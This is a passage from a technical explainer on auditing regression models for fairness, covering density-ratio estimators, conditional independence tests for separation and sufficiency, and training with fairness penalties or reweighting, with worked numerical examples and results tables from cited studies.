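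Noise may partly explain the low agreement on Insurance. If men and women get similar predictions from all 22 models, the models' true scores are close together and small errors can reorder them. With 650 people in each group, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance averages about 0.05 even when independence holds exactly, so noise could easily reverse the order of two models with true distances of 0.02 and 0.03.

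### Exact measures can disagree

Even without any estimation error, these measures can rank models differently. Suppose the groups are equally large. Model X gives a low prediction to 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, and a high one to everyone else. Model Y gives an extremely high prediction to 10% of group 1 and 1% of group 0, and the same moderate prediction to everyone else. The exact scores are:

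| | Model X | Model Y | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | 0.20 | 0.09 | Y |
| Maximal correlation | 0.200 | 0.197 | Almost tied |
| Mean independence ratio | 1.08 | 1.41 | X |

Model Y has a high mean ratio because extreme predictions are ten times as common in group 1 as in group 0. Its Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is small because few people get those predictions. An auditor might prefer the mean ratio if they care most about rare, extreme premiums, or the distance if they care about how many people are affected.

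The 2024 study also reports Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. On the crime data, the Pearson correlation between the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and the mean ratio is only 0.53, compared with a Spearman correlation of 0.81. Some of this difference is expected, because the mean ratio grows much faster than the distance as groups move apart. For two equally large normal groups whose means are 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations apart, the distance is 0.38, 0.68 and 0.87, while the mean ratio is 1.9, 28 and about 4,050. Both measures rank these three cases in the same order, but their Pearson correlation is 0.79.

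So the 2024 correlations can't show how much of the disagreement is error. That requires comparing methods that estimate the same quantity, as the 2025 study mostly does.

### Five group classifiers

In 2025 the researchers kept the mean ratios for all three criteria but changed the group classifier. They used plain logistic regression, two versions with a penalty on large coefficients (ridge and lasso), and two versions with kernels (Gaussian and polynomial), which let the log odds follow a curve.

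Logistic regression, ridge and lasso ranked the models almost identically, with correlations from 0.87 to 1.00 across all criteria and datasets. Almajed and colleagues explain that a penalty changes little when a classifier has only one or two inputs. All three methods also assume that the log odds are linear in the inputs, so if that assumption is wrong, all three will be wrong.

The classifiers with kernels often gave different rankings:

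| Classifiers compared | Criterion | Law School | Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic and Gaussian | Independence | 0.84 | 0.11 | −0.49 |
| | Separation | 0.89 | 0.12 | −0.40 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Logistic and polynomial | Independence | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0.13 |
| | Separation | 0.39 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| | Sufficiency | −0.36 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gaussian and polynomial | Independence | 0.10 | −0.58 | −0.67 |
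| | Separation | 0.34 | 0.59 | −0.59 |
| | Sufficiency | −0.66 | −0.42 | −0.70 |

All of these classifiers estimate the same true density ratios. When two of them rank the models very differently, at least one must have errors that are large relative to the true differences between the models, but the table can't show which one. On the crime data, for example, logistic regression might be missing a real difference in spread, or the Gaussian kernel might be fitting chance patterns.

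In their simulations, Steinberg and colleagues added random radial basis functions, which are bumps similar to Gaussian kernels, to logistic regression so that their classifier could fit curves. The Gaussian version in the 2025 study is probably closer to their method than plain logistic regression is. Plain logistic regression matches the code of the fairmodels package (*Regression metrics*).

The paper reports the same comparison of logistic regression with the polynomial kernel in two tables, but the figures differ. For separation on the crime data, one table gives −0.07 and the other 0.69. For independence, they give −0.35 and −0.65. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If it comes from running the experiment twice, one method's ranking can change between runs about as much as the rankings of two methods differ from each other.

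### The least-squares methods

The study also scored the models with LSIF and with uLSIF at four settings of α. The table shows how well the independence scores from each agreed with those from logistic regression.

| Method | Law School | Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| uLSIF, α = 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| uLSIF, α = 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.04 | −0.37 |
| uLSIF, α = 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
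| uLSIF, α = 1 | −0.44 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

For sufficiency, most of the correlations were negative. LSIF's correlation with logistic regression was −0.45 on both Law School and Crime.

Only the first row compares estimates of the same quantity. The paper doesn't define α, but it cites a Python package in which α produces the relative ratio. The documentation of an earlier release, PyPI's *A Python Package for Density Ratio Estimation*, lists a single method, the relative version of uLSIF, with α from 0 to 1. *A Python Package for Density Ratio Estimation* by Makiyama, Daigavane and Mierzejewski, which covers the current release, calls the ordinary version uLSIF and the relative version RuLSIF. The study's "uLSIF" with a positive α is therefore almost certainly the relative version.

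At α = 1, the ranking reflects only estimation error. That error can still depend on how unfair a model is, which may explain the −0.44 on Law School. The fitted curve falls towards zero away from group 1's records, so its average can be lower for a model whose predictions for group 0 are very different from those for group 1.

The other settings can also give misleading results. If the Insurance data contain about as many men as women, the exact mean at α = 0.5 is close to 1 for every model, and at α = 0.75 it falls as unfairness increases.

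Some of the agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. On the crime data, the independence scores at α = 0.75 and α = 1 have a correlation of 1.00, but this may depend on one model. Kendall correlations compare how often two methods put a pair of models in the same order or in opposite orders. For α = 0.25 and α = 0.75, the Spearman and Kendall correlations are both 0.72. For α = 0.5 and α = 0.75, the Spearman correlation is 0.49 and the Kendall correlation is 0.47. These values are consistent with 21 of the 22 models having exactly the same score at α = 0.75, 20 being tied at α = 0.25, and 17 being tied at α = 0.5.

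Identical scores could also explain the undefined separation correlations on the crime data, because a correlation is undefined if one method gives all 22 models the same score. On Insurance, every separation correlation involving α = 1 is undefined too.

The estimators still disagree when the relative ratios are left out. LSIF and logistic regression both estimate the ordinary ratio, but their correlations for independence are only 0.51, 0.28 and 0.08. The random choice of kernel centres may contribute to the disagreement. Makiyama and colleagues advise fixing the random seed to make that choice repeatable.

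### Simulated groups with known answers

To find out why the classifiers disagreed, Almajed and colleagues generated 40 datasets of 1,000 people each, with 500 in each group. Each group's values came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Group 0's mean was always 0, while group 1's rose by 0.1 from one dataset to the next, from 0 to 3.9. Because they knew the densities, they could calculate the true independence value for each dataset. The table shows the rank correlation between true and estimated values within each set of ten datasets.

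| Gap between means | Logistic | Ridge | Lasso | Gaussian | Polynomial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 1 to 1.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 2 to 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 3 to 3.9 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.85 | −0.21 | 0.66 |

The average falls from 0.94 to 0.66, mostly because of the polynomial kernel. Without it, the average falls only from 0.94 to 0.88. Ridge also does worse at the widest gaps, perhaps because its penalty keeps the slope too shallow when the true slope is steep.

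The simulation favours the linear classifiers because its groups are normal with equal variances. Logistic regression has exactly the right form for such data, so kernels can only add error. The table therefore doesn't show that logistic regression is the most accurate choice for real data.

A high rank correlation also doesn't mean that the estimates are close to the true values. As the gap grows from 3 to 3.9, the exact mean ratio rises from about 4,050 to about 2 million. An estimator that always returned a thousandth of the true value would still have a rank correlation of 1. This matters to an auditor with only one model, who can't use a ranking and needs to know how large the violation is.

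The comparison was repeated for separation, with an added second column that had the same normal distribution in both groups. At the narrowest gaps, every pair of classifiers had a correlation of at least 0.84. At the widest, the correlation was 0.09 between logistic regression and the polynomial kernel, and −0.35 between the two kernels.

They calculated true values only for independence. But if the shifted column is the prediction and the added column is the target, the true separation value equals the true independence value, because the target is unrelated to both the prediction and the group. That also means the simulation leaves out the main difficulty in measuring separation, since the target doesn't differ between groups and the classifier given only the target has nothing to learn.

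### Capping the probabilities

Almajed and colleagues capped the probabilities to test whether extreme ones caused the disagreement. In the earlier crime example, a cap of 0.9 reduced the independence value from 79.78 to 0.94.

The same example suggests that the researchers' choice of labels made the value larger. With a cap of 0.999, the 112 communities above the cap have odds of 999 each, which adds about 56 to the average odds over all 1,994 communities. The formula multiplies the average odds by n₀/n₁, and the reported value at that cap is 46.17, so n₀/n₁ can't exceed about 0.82. The larger group must therefore be coded as 1, which is the coding that gave the higher mean ratio in the earlier example with groups of 10% and 90%.

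The researchers next applied a cap of 0.99 to the ten simulated datasets with the widest gaps. The table gives the correlations before and after.

| Classifiers compared | Independence | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic and ridge | 0.89 → 1.00 | 0.89 → 1.00 |
| Logistic and Gaussian | 0.82 → 0.90 | 0.76 → 0.88 |
| Logistic and polynomial | −0.12 → 0.98 | 0.09 → 0.71 |
| Gaussian and polynomial | −0.35 → 0.95 | −0.35 → 0.47 |

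The classifiers agree much better after capping, but they no longer estimate the mean ratio. With groups of equal size, capping probabilities at 0.99 limits each person's independence ratio to 99. Even with exact probabilities, the capped mean would rise only from about 31 to about 42 as the gap grows from 3 to 3.9, while the uncapped mean would rise from 4,050 to 2 million. The capped mean may still be a useful statistic, but it depends mainly on how many people the classifier can place in group 1 with near certainty, because most of its value comes from people at the cap.

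On the real data, the same cap had mixed results. For independence, the correlation between the two kernel classifiers stayed at −0.58 on Crime and −0.67 on Insurance, and fell from 0.10 to −0.21 on Law School. The paper also reports that the correlation between lasso and the Gaussian kernel on Crime rose from 0.53 to 0.64. The 0.53 doesn't match the paper's main table, which lists this correlation as 0.02 for independence, 0.05 for separation and 0.60 for sufficiency.

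The unchanged correlations suggest that few of the kernel classifiers' probabilities were above 0.99 on those two datasets. If so, extreme probabilities can't explain why the two kernels disagree there, and Almajed and colleagues conclude that other factors probably contribute.

### Rankings, held-out data and mutual information

The way the studies ranked scores could by itself create some disagreement. According to the documentation of *fairness_check_regression*, a mean ratio is better the closer it is to 1. But Almajed and colleagues describe correlating the raw scores and don't mention converting them to distances from 1. If three models score 0.7, 1 and 1.3, ranking by raw score makes the model with 0.7 the fairest, while ranking by distance from 1 makes the model with 1 the fairest and ties the other two.

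This shouldn't affect exact ordinary ratios, whose mean is never below 1. It also shouldn't affect independence scores from plain logistic regression evaluated on its own training records, because the average fitted probability then equals group 1's share and the estimate can't fall below 1. But it can affect the least-squares methods, capped scores, and estimates of separation and sufficiency.

The 2025 paper also doesn't say whether the researchers used held-out data for the group classifiers' predictions or checked the classifiers' calibration. This matters most for the kernel classifiers, which are the most flexible. If the researchers did neither, their results may show what happens when an auditor swaps classifiers without checking them, and a careful audit might produce less disagreement.

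Neither study tested mutual information, although Steinberg and colleagues found it more numerically robust than the mean ratio. Both measures could have come from the same group classifiers. Comparing them on the same 22 models would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the classifiers' probabilities and how much from averaging their odds.

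## How can an auditor tell a real disparity from estimation error?

Even if a model satisfies a criterion exactly, a finite sample will rarely give a mean ratio of exactly 1 or a mutual information of exactly 0. An auditor who estimates 0.02 bits needs to know how often a fair model would give an estimate that large. For independence, the auditor can find this out by shuffling the group labels, without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. For separation with a continuous target, or sufficiency with a continuous prediction, every usable test depends on an assumption about the data.

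### Shuffling the group labels

A shuffle test of independence has five steps:

1. Compute the chosen measure on the real data.
2. Shuffle the column of group labels, leaving the predictions where they are.
3. Compute the measure again in exactly the same way. If it uses a group classifier, retrain the classifier on the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are, say, 999 shuffles.
5. Count the shuffles that gave a measure at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000.

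The result is the p-value, and the added 1 counts the real arrangement. If independence holds, the real labels are one more random arrangement, so the real measure is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 values. An auditor who reports a violation only when the p-value is 0.05 or less will therefore raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

Suppose three women have predictions of $9,000, $10,000 and $11,000, and three men have $6,000, $7,000 and $8,000. There are 20 ways to assign three "woman" labels to six people. Only two of them, the real one and the one that swaps the two groups, give a difference between the averages as large as $3,000. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, so with six people even the most extreme result can't bring it down to 0.05.

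A p-value measures neither the probability that the model is fair nor the size of a disparity. With a million customers, a difference of a few dollars can give a tiny p-value.

A weak group classifier doesn't cause extra false alarms here, because it is just as weak on the shuffled data. It can still miss a violation, as a linear classifier would in the example with doubled distances.

Retraining a classifier 999 times can be slow. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a test that needs no shuffling and uses the classifier's AUC, the probability that a random member of group 1 gets a higher output than a random member of group 0. Under independence the AUC is 0.5, and a standard rank test can check whether the observed value differs from 0.5 by more than chance. In one comparison using logistic regression, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled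 Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) found that this test had more power to detect a real difference than a test based on the classifier's accuracy. For audits with several sensitive attributes, *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) describes shuffle tests of whether predictions are independent of all the attributes jointly.

Shuffling can mislead an auditor who only wants to compare averages. With doubled distances, the two groups have equal averages, but group 1's variance is four times as large. If group 0 has 900 students and group 1 has 100, shuffling mixes the small group's widely spread values into both groups, which makes the difference between averages look more precise than it is. An auditor testing at the 5% level then finds a difference in averages about 25% of the time, although there is none. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*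 (2020) corrects for this by dividing the measure by its estimated standard error, in the real data and after each shuffle.

### Why the same shuffle fails for separation and sufficiency

Shuffling the group labels breaks every link between the group and the other columns. Separation allows a link between group and target, so if the target differs between groups, the shuffled data don't look like data from a model that satisfies separation.

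For example, S2's estimated separation gap was 0.16 bits instead of zero when the mark-only classifier output 0.5 for everyone. Shuffling removes any information the mark carries about the group, so the same classifier's output of 0.5 becomes correct and the estimate is close to zero. The estimates from all 999 shuffles are below 0.16, so the auditor wrongly reports a violation with a p-value of 0.001.

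For sufficiency, the shuffle wrongly removes the link between group and prediction. If sufficiency holds and the target differs between groups, that link must exist, because independence and sufficiency can't both hold in that case.

If the target has only a few values, the auditor can shuffle labels separately among people with the same value, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls a local permutation test. For the insurer's yes-or-no flag, the auditor would shuffle labels among the 80 expensive customers and separately among the 120 others. This preserves the target gap and controls false alarms exactly. But if no two customers have the same cost, no label can be swapped with another, so every shuffle returns the original data and the p-value is always 1.

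### No test works in every case

Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that this problem has no general solution. Suppose the conditioning variable is continuous and a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time in every population where conditional independence holds. Then the test detects any given violation at most 5% of the time, however large the violation or the sample.

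A tiny change to the data can make separation hold without making a model fair. Suppose a model predicts $3,000 more for women than for men with the same cost, and the insurer records costs to many decimal places. If someone changes the sixth decimal to an even digit for every man and an odd digit for every woman, the exact cost determines the customer's sex. The prediction then adds no information about sex, so separation holds. But each cost has changed by less than a thousandth of a cent, and nobody would call the model fair because of that.

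An auditor could check for odd and even digits, but the group could be hidden in the target in endless other ways, and the auditor can't rule them all out from a sample where each cost occurs once. A test that must not report a disparity in any of these artificial populations can't report one in the original population either. Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020) use a similar construction in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* to prove that any population with bounded continuous values has a conditionally independent counterpart whose values differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

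The difficulty remains even when A is binary. Shah and Peters point out that their theorem covers comparisons of two groups' conditional distributions, which separation and sufficiency require. The difficulty depends on the conditioning variable, which is the target for separation and the prediction for sufficiency. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, add that even a discrete conditioning variable causes the same difficulty if it has so many values that two people almost never share one.

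### What smoothness restores

Testing becomes possible if the auditor assumes that people with nearly equal targets are nearly comparable. Neykov and colleagues require the distribution of each of the other two variables to change by at most L × |y − y′| between targets y and y′, for some constant L. In the exam example, the probability of belonging to group 1 changes by at most 2.5 percentage points per mark. In the population with odd and even digits, that probability jumps between 0 and 1, so the assumption excludes that population.

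Under this assumption and a similar one for populations that violate the criterion, the smallest violation that a test can reliably detect shrinks as n^(−2/5) when the prediction and the group are both categorical. Halving that violation takes about 5.7 times as many records, compared with four times for halving the error of an ordinary average. If all three variables are continuous, the rate depends on how smooth the densities are. At the basic level of smoothness, the rate is n^(−2/7), and halving the smallest detectable violation takes about 11 times as many records.

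An audit with two groups and a continuous prediction fits neither case, but the auditor can make it fit the first by sorting predictions into a fixed number of bins. Binning may hide a violation of separation but can't create one, because if the prediction is independent of the group given the target, so is any function of the prediction.

Binning the target is riskier. Suppose the auditor shuffles labels within ten-mark bins to test S2. Inside a bin, group 1's marks are still about 0.8 points higher on average, so its predictions are too, even though separation holds. With 1,000 students, 0.8 points is about one standard error. With 10,000, it is more than three, and a false alarm is very likely. Collecting more data therefore makes the test worse unless the bins also get narrower. Kim and colleagues prove that, under one of their smoothness conditions, the excess false-alarm rate is at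 most proportional to √n × h², where h is the bin width. Under their weakest condition, the bound is looser and proportional to √n × h.

Narrow bins contain few people to shuffle, which reduces power. Kim and colleagues therefore also propose two sets of bins. The auditor shuffles within narrow bins, which limits false alarms, but computes the measure with wider ones.

### Redrawing the labels

Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, avoid bins by generating new labels that keep the target gap. For separation, the steps are:

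1. Estimate P(A=1 | y), the probability of group 1 given the target.
2. Give each person in the audit a new label, drawn with that probability. Ignore the prediction.
3. Recompute the measure with the new labels.
4. Repeat many times and calculate the p-value as in the shuffle test.

The insurance customer who cost $8,412 had a 0.60 probability of being a woman given that cost, so she gets the label "woman" in about 60% of the redraws. For sufficiency, the auditor would instead use her 0.50 probability of being a woman given the prediction.

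Romano and colleagues estimate the probability of each group given the target by applying Bayes' rule to kernel density estimates of the target in each group. They fit a neural network once, on separate records, to predict S from A and Y, and then compute its squared error on the audit records. If the group carries information about the prediction that the target doesn't, the error is smaller with the real group labels than with redrawn ones. They therefore calculate the p-value from the number of redraws whose error is no larger than the error with the real labels.

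If the probabilities in step 1 are right, the test controls the rate of false alarms exactly. The theorem by Shah and Peters doesn't apply in that case, because the auditor knows how the group depends on the target. Wrong probabilities give the redrawn labels the wrong target gap, and the test can then reject a model that satisfies separation.

Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, bound how much estimation error can raise the false-alarm rate. The rate exceeds its nominal level by at most the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of all the labels together. For two groups, this distance is at most about the square root of the summed squared errors in the probabilities, provided the probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. With 1,000 people, errors of 0.01 each and a nominal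 level of 0.05, the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05 + 0.32 = 0.37. With errors of 0.001, it is at most about 0.08. These are worst cases, and Berrett and colleagues expect the excess to be smaller for simple measures.

The bound assumes that the auditor estimated the probabilities from other records, which can be ones the audit couldn't use. For separation, an insurer can use past customers whose sex and costs it knows but whom the model never scored. For sufficiency, it can use current customers whose costs aren't known yet.

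### Permuting instead of redrawing

Berrett and colleagues propose rearranging the existing group labels, favoring arrangements that fit the gap in the target between the groups. Their algorithm pairs people at random and decides for each pair whether to swap labels. If person i is in group 1 and person j is in group 0, the odds of a swap are O(y_j) / O(y_i), where O(y) is the odds of being in group 1 given the target. Two students in different groups with the same mark swap labels with probability 0.5. If the student in group 1 has a mark of 70 and the other has 60, the odds are 0.37 and the probability is 0.27. The algorithm then forms new pairs and repeats, and Berrett and colleagues used 50 rounds for each new arrangement.

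The permutations depend only on the ratio of the odds, so an error that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor doesn't change them. If an auditor trained the classifier with equal weight on both groups and forgot to correct for group size, the permutations would still be correct, but the redraws would be wrong.

Berrett and colleagues ran simulations with 50 records and a continuous variable in place of the group, deliberately using a wrong model for that variable. Both methods raised too many false alarms, but permuting often raised far fewer, though it was slightly less likely to detect real violations. When they instead estimated the model on separate records, the false-alarm rate was already close to 5% once the separate records outnumbered the test records.

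### Results for continuous targets

Romano and colleagues first tried their test on simulated data with 90% of people in one group. An ordinary linear model had a typical error of 1.79 in the larger group and 5.48 in the smaller one, and the test gave a p-value of 0.001. For a model they had trained to approximate separation, the p-value was 0.476.

Romano and colleagues then tested models on two real datasets, splitting each at random 20 times: a US survey of medical spending and use with 15,656 people, and Communities and Crime, with communities divided at 10% Black residents instead of 50%. Tests of ordinary linear models and neural networks gave small p-values on both datasets. For models trained for separation, the p-values were spread between 0 and 1, as one would expect if separation held, but low power can also produce such a spread. Each crime test used about 400 communities, with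 only about 160 in the smaller group. They warn that their test won't detect every violation and that it assumes independent records, which neighbouring communities may not be.

*Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation* (Lai and Guan, 2024) extends the approach to several sensitive attributes at once, such as the percentages of Black, Hispanic and Asian residents. Estimating the joint distribution of many attributes given the target is hard, so the method estimates the distribution of the target given the attributes and uses that to derive the permutation. This helps little with one binary attribute, because P(A=1 | y) is a single curve.

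Their measure is the kernel partial correlation, which is 0 under separation and 1 if the target and the attributes together determine the prediction. It doesn't depend on the estimated densities, though the p-value does. In their simulations, where they knew the true densities, the measure and the test were consistent about which models violated separation more. Their printed formula for the p-value counts the permutations whose measure is at or below the real value. That suits the squared error of Romano and colleagues, which gets smaller when separation is violated. The kernel partial correlation gets larger, so an auditor should count the permutations at or above the real value, as Berrett and colleagues do.

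All of these tests assume that the auditor fixes the sample in advance. Someone who checks the p-value every month and stops when it falls below 0.05 will raise too many false alarms. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) proposes a test that lets the auditor stop at any time and estimates the required conditional distributions as records arrive. When those distributions are unknown, the test controls false alarms only approximately.

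### Comparing the losses of two classifiers

An auditor can use the standard error of a mutual information estimate to give a range for the size of a violation, which a p-value does not provide. For separation and sufficiency, the estimate is the difference between two classifiers' average losses. To find its standard error, the auditor calculates the difference in loss for each held-out person, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of people.

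For S1, whose separation gap is 0.13 bits, the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.57 bits if both classifiers are exact. With 1,000 held-out students, the standard error is 0.018 bits and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.17. With 100 students, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.24.

The interval accounts for chance variation in the held-out records but not for the classifiers' errors. In the S2 example with the weak classifier, more data would only narrow the interval around the wrong value of 0.16. The method also becomes unreliable when separation almost holds, because the two classifiers then give almost the same probabilities. This makes the average difference and its standard error close to zero, and their ratio may not follow a normal distribution.

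Shah and Peters offer a test that tolerates larger errors in the fitted models. The auditor predicts S from Y with one regression and A from Y with another, multiplies each person's two prediction errors, and averages the products. Under separation, this average should be near zero, and dividing it by its standard error gives an approximately normal statistic. This approximation requires the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n, so a good model of S can make up for a mediocre model of A. But the test detects only differences in average predictions. It would miss the disparity among the $10,000 customers, whose predictions had the same average for men and women but different spreads.

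### The smaller group and the overlap

The size of the smaller group largely determines the precision of an audit. If predictions have a standard deviation of σ in each group, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes. It is 0.063σ with 500 people in each group and 0.145σ with 50 in one and 950 in the other. Adding a million people to the larger group would reduce the second figure only to 0.141σ.

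Likewise, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance has to exceed roughly 1.36 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) for a p-value below 0.05, which is 0.09 for the even split and 0.20 for the uneven one. To find out what an audit could have missed, the auditor can add a known disparity to the predictions, such as five points for everyone in group 1, and see how often the test detects it in random subsamples.

For separation, even a large group helps little if its members' targets rarely occur in the other group. In the exam example, a student with a mark of 90 has a 97% probability of being in group 1 and keeps that label in almost every redraw. The sum of 4p(1 − p) over all records, where p is the probability of group 1 given the target, is a rough count of the useful records. For 1,000 students it is about 800, but it would be about 200 if the groups' mean marks were three standard deviations apart instead of one. For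 sufficiency, p is the probability of group 1 given the prediction.

### When group membership is missing or inferred

Many organisations don't record race or other sensitive attributes. If only some people disclose their group, using only their records can create a false disparity. Suppose 30% of women and 30% of men have high predictions, but half of the women with high predictions decline to state their sex. Among the women who remain, only 18% have high predictions. An auditor who ran a shuffle test would conclude that the 12-point gap is real, because the test can't show that the missing records differ from the rest.

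Other auditors infer the group, for example from names and addresses. If the errors are unrelated to the prediction among people of the same true group, they shrink an independence gap by a known factor:

inferred gap = true gap × [P(A=1 | inferred 1) − P(A=1 | inferred 0)]

Suppose 10% of people are in group 1 and a method for inferring group membership labels 90% of each group correctly. Only half of the people it assigns to group 1 belong there, compared with about 1% of those it assigns to group 0. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between these two shares, 0.49, so about half of the gap disappears. An auditor who knows the true group for a random subsample can estimate this factor and divide the measured gap by it. For separation, the auditor has to estimate the factor among people with similar target values.

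The errors can also exaggerate a gap if the auditor infers group membership from the same information the model uses. In the earlier example of premiums set by district, customers in group 1 paid $1,800 more on average. An auditor who assigned everyone in the south to group 1 and everyone in the north to group 0 would report the whole $3,000 difference between the districts. Among customers who actually cost $2,000, the auditor would again report a gap of $3,000, although the true gap is about $1,700. Colorado's draft test for life insurers, which relies on estimated race, could have this problem if the estimates and the premiums both use addresses.

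*Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (2022) takes a more cautious approach for yes-or-no predictions. It considers the worst violation of separation that could exist when the true groups are unknown, rather than treating the inferred group labels as true, and looks for classifiers that minimize this worst case.

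## Can the estimates be used to train fairer regression models?

In tests on public data, training with these estimates brought regression models much closer to independence or separation, but usually made them somewhat less accurate. Training can also lower an estimate by changing the model in ways that increase the estimate's error, so a low value of the same estimate after training is weak evidence that the model is fair.

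### A penalty for revealing the group

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters that minimise the average prediction error. In their second 2020 paper, Steinberg and colleagues minimise a sum instead:

prediction error + λ × parameter penalty + γ × fairness penalty

The parameter penalty is a standard guard against overfitting. The weight γ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for fairness.

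The fairness penalty comes from the information gaps. The independence gap is I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A | S), where H(A) is the uncertainty about a person's group and H(A | S) is what remains of it given the prediction. Changing the model can't change H(A), so training only has to raise H(A | S). For separation, the same reasoning leaves only H(A | Y, S). If a is each person's actual group and a group classifier supplies the probabilities, then

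independence penalty = average of log P(a | s)

separation penalty = average of log P(a | y, s)

Each penalty is high when the classifier identifies people's groups confidently and correctly.

The sufficiency penalty is the separation penalty minus the independence penalty. Training can lower this penalty by making the prediction reveal more about the group, which the developer may not want. As shown earlier, a model that predicts only each group's mean mark satisfies sufficiency.

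The classifier needs refitting whenever the predictions change. Suppose training starts from S1 in the exam example and keeps the original classifier, which associates high predictions with group 1. Moving group 1's predictions to 10 points below group 0's would then give a very low penalty, although the groups would be just as easy to tell apart.

### Refitting the classifier with one formula

Logistic regression has no closed-form solution, so refitting it would require an iterative search inside every step of the main search. Steinberg and colleagues use least-squares probabilistic classification instead, a method that Sugiyama published in 2010. It codes membership of a group as 0 or 1 and fits the codes by least squares. Let Φ be a table with one row per person and one column per classifier input, and let a be the list of codes. The classifier's weights are

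ψ = (ΦᵀΦ + κI)⁻¹ Φᵀa

where κ discourages large weights. This has the same form as the uLSIF solution. With quadratic terms, the separation classifier has six inputs (1, S, Y, S², Y² and S × Y), so each refit means solving six equations, however many people are in the data.

The fitted values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For S1, with κ = 0, the least-squares line for group 1 is 0.5 + (s − 55)/30. At a prediction of 75 it gives 1.17 for group 1 and −0.17 for group 0. Sugiyama's method replaces negative values with zero, but the logarithm of zero is infinite. Steinberg and colleagues instead pass each value t through a smooth function that is always positive,

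softplus(t) = log(1 + e^(βt)) / β

and divide by the sum over the groups. With β = 10, the probability of group 1 at a prediction of 75 becomes 0.985, close to the exact 0.982. The approximation is worse at a prediction of 66, where it gives 0.85 instead of 0.90.

Every step of this calculation is differentiable, so software can compute how a small change in the regression model alters the predictions, then the classifier's weights, and finally the penalty. The change in the weights matters because the weights minimise a squared error, while the penalty uses logarithms. If the classifier were an unpenalised logistic regression, its weights would minimise the logarithmic loss, so a tiny change in them would have almost no effect on the penalty.

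Steinberg and colleagues also tried logistic regression with the same quadratic terms, refitting it at every evaluation of the loss. It gave equivalent trade-offs between accuracy and fairness but took much longer.

### Results on crime and grades

They trained linear models on the Communities and Crime and Law School data, varied γ, and measured accuracy and fairness on held-out records. For comparison, they trained the same models with both pair penalties from Berk and colleagues, only one of which lets opposite differences cancel.

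The information penalty gave the best trade-offs on the crime data when its classifier had quadratic terms, but performed poorly with a linear classifier. The cancelling penalty was about as good at some weights but never fully achieved independence or separation. At high weights, separation got worse again. The other pair penalty achieved neither criterion. The results on the law school data were mostly similar, except that the linear classifier was also adequate.

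The weaknesses of linear classifiers in an audit also affect training. Linear classifiers miss differences in spread, so the independence penalty has no effect once the groups' average predictions are equal. They can also find false violations of separation, so the separation penalty can make a fair model less fair.

The information penalty was also much faster on large datasets. The pair penalties compare every member of one group with every member of the other, which is a million pairs for two groups of 1,000, so doubling the data roughly quadruples their running time but only doubles the information penalty's.

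The comparison leaves out sufficiency because the linear models already satisfied it without a penalty. It therefore provides no evidence on whether the sufficiency penalty works.

### Reweighting the training data

Xi and Yu change the data instead of the loss. Their method, FairReweighing, gives a person in group a with target y the weight

W(a, y) = P(a) p(y) / p(a, y)

and then trains any regression model on the weighted records. The weight is itself a density ratio, because it equals p(y) / p(y | a), the density of the target among everyone divided by its density in the person's own group.

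In the exam example, 82% of students with a mark of 70 are in group 1. Each group 1 student with that mark gets a weight of 0.50/0.82 = 0.61, while each group 0 student with that mark gets 0.50/0.18 = 2.7. Both groups have the same distribution of marks in the weighted data, which removes the target gap. But a group 0 student with a mark of 90 gets a weight of 17, so a few unusual students can strongly influence the model.

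Xi and Yu estimate the three densities separately, either by counting neighbours within a fixed radius or by kernel density estimation. Their approach therefore has the problem that direct methods avoid. With two groups, a developer could instead get the weights from a single classifier that predicts the group from y, because W(a, y) also equals P(a) / P(a | y).

For yes-or-no targets, FairReweighing reduces to an older method, Reweighing, which gets the probabilities by counting. The two methods gave identical results for gender on Xi and Yu's credit and heart disease data.

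For regression, they trained linear models on half of each dataset, tested them on the other half, and averaged the results of 20 runs. The table gives R² (the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain) and the two separation measures from Steinberg and colleagues (the mean ratio and the estimated gap). Narasimhan and colleagues designed the remaining method to make a model rank pairs of people equally well across groups.

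| Training method | Law School: R² | Ratio | Gap | Crime: R² | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.526 | 1.240 | 0.056 | 0.626 | 1.579 | 0.191 |
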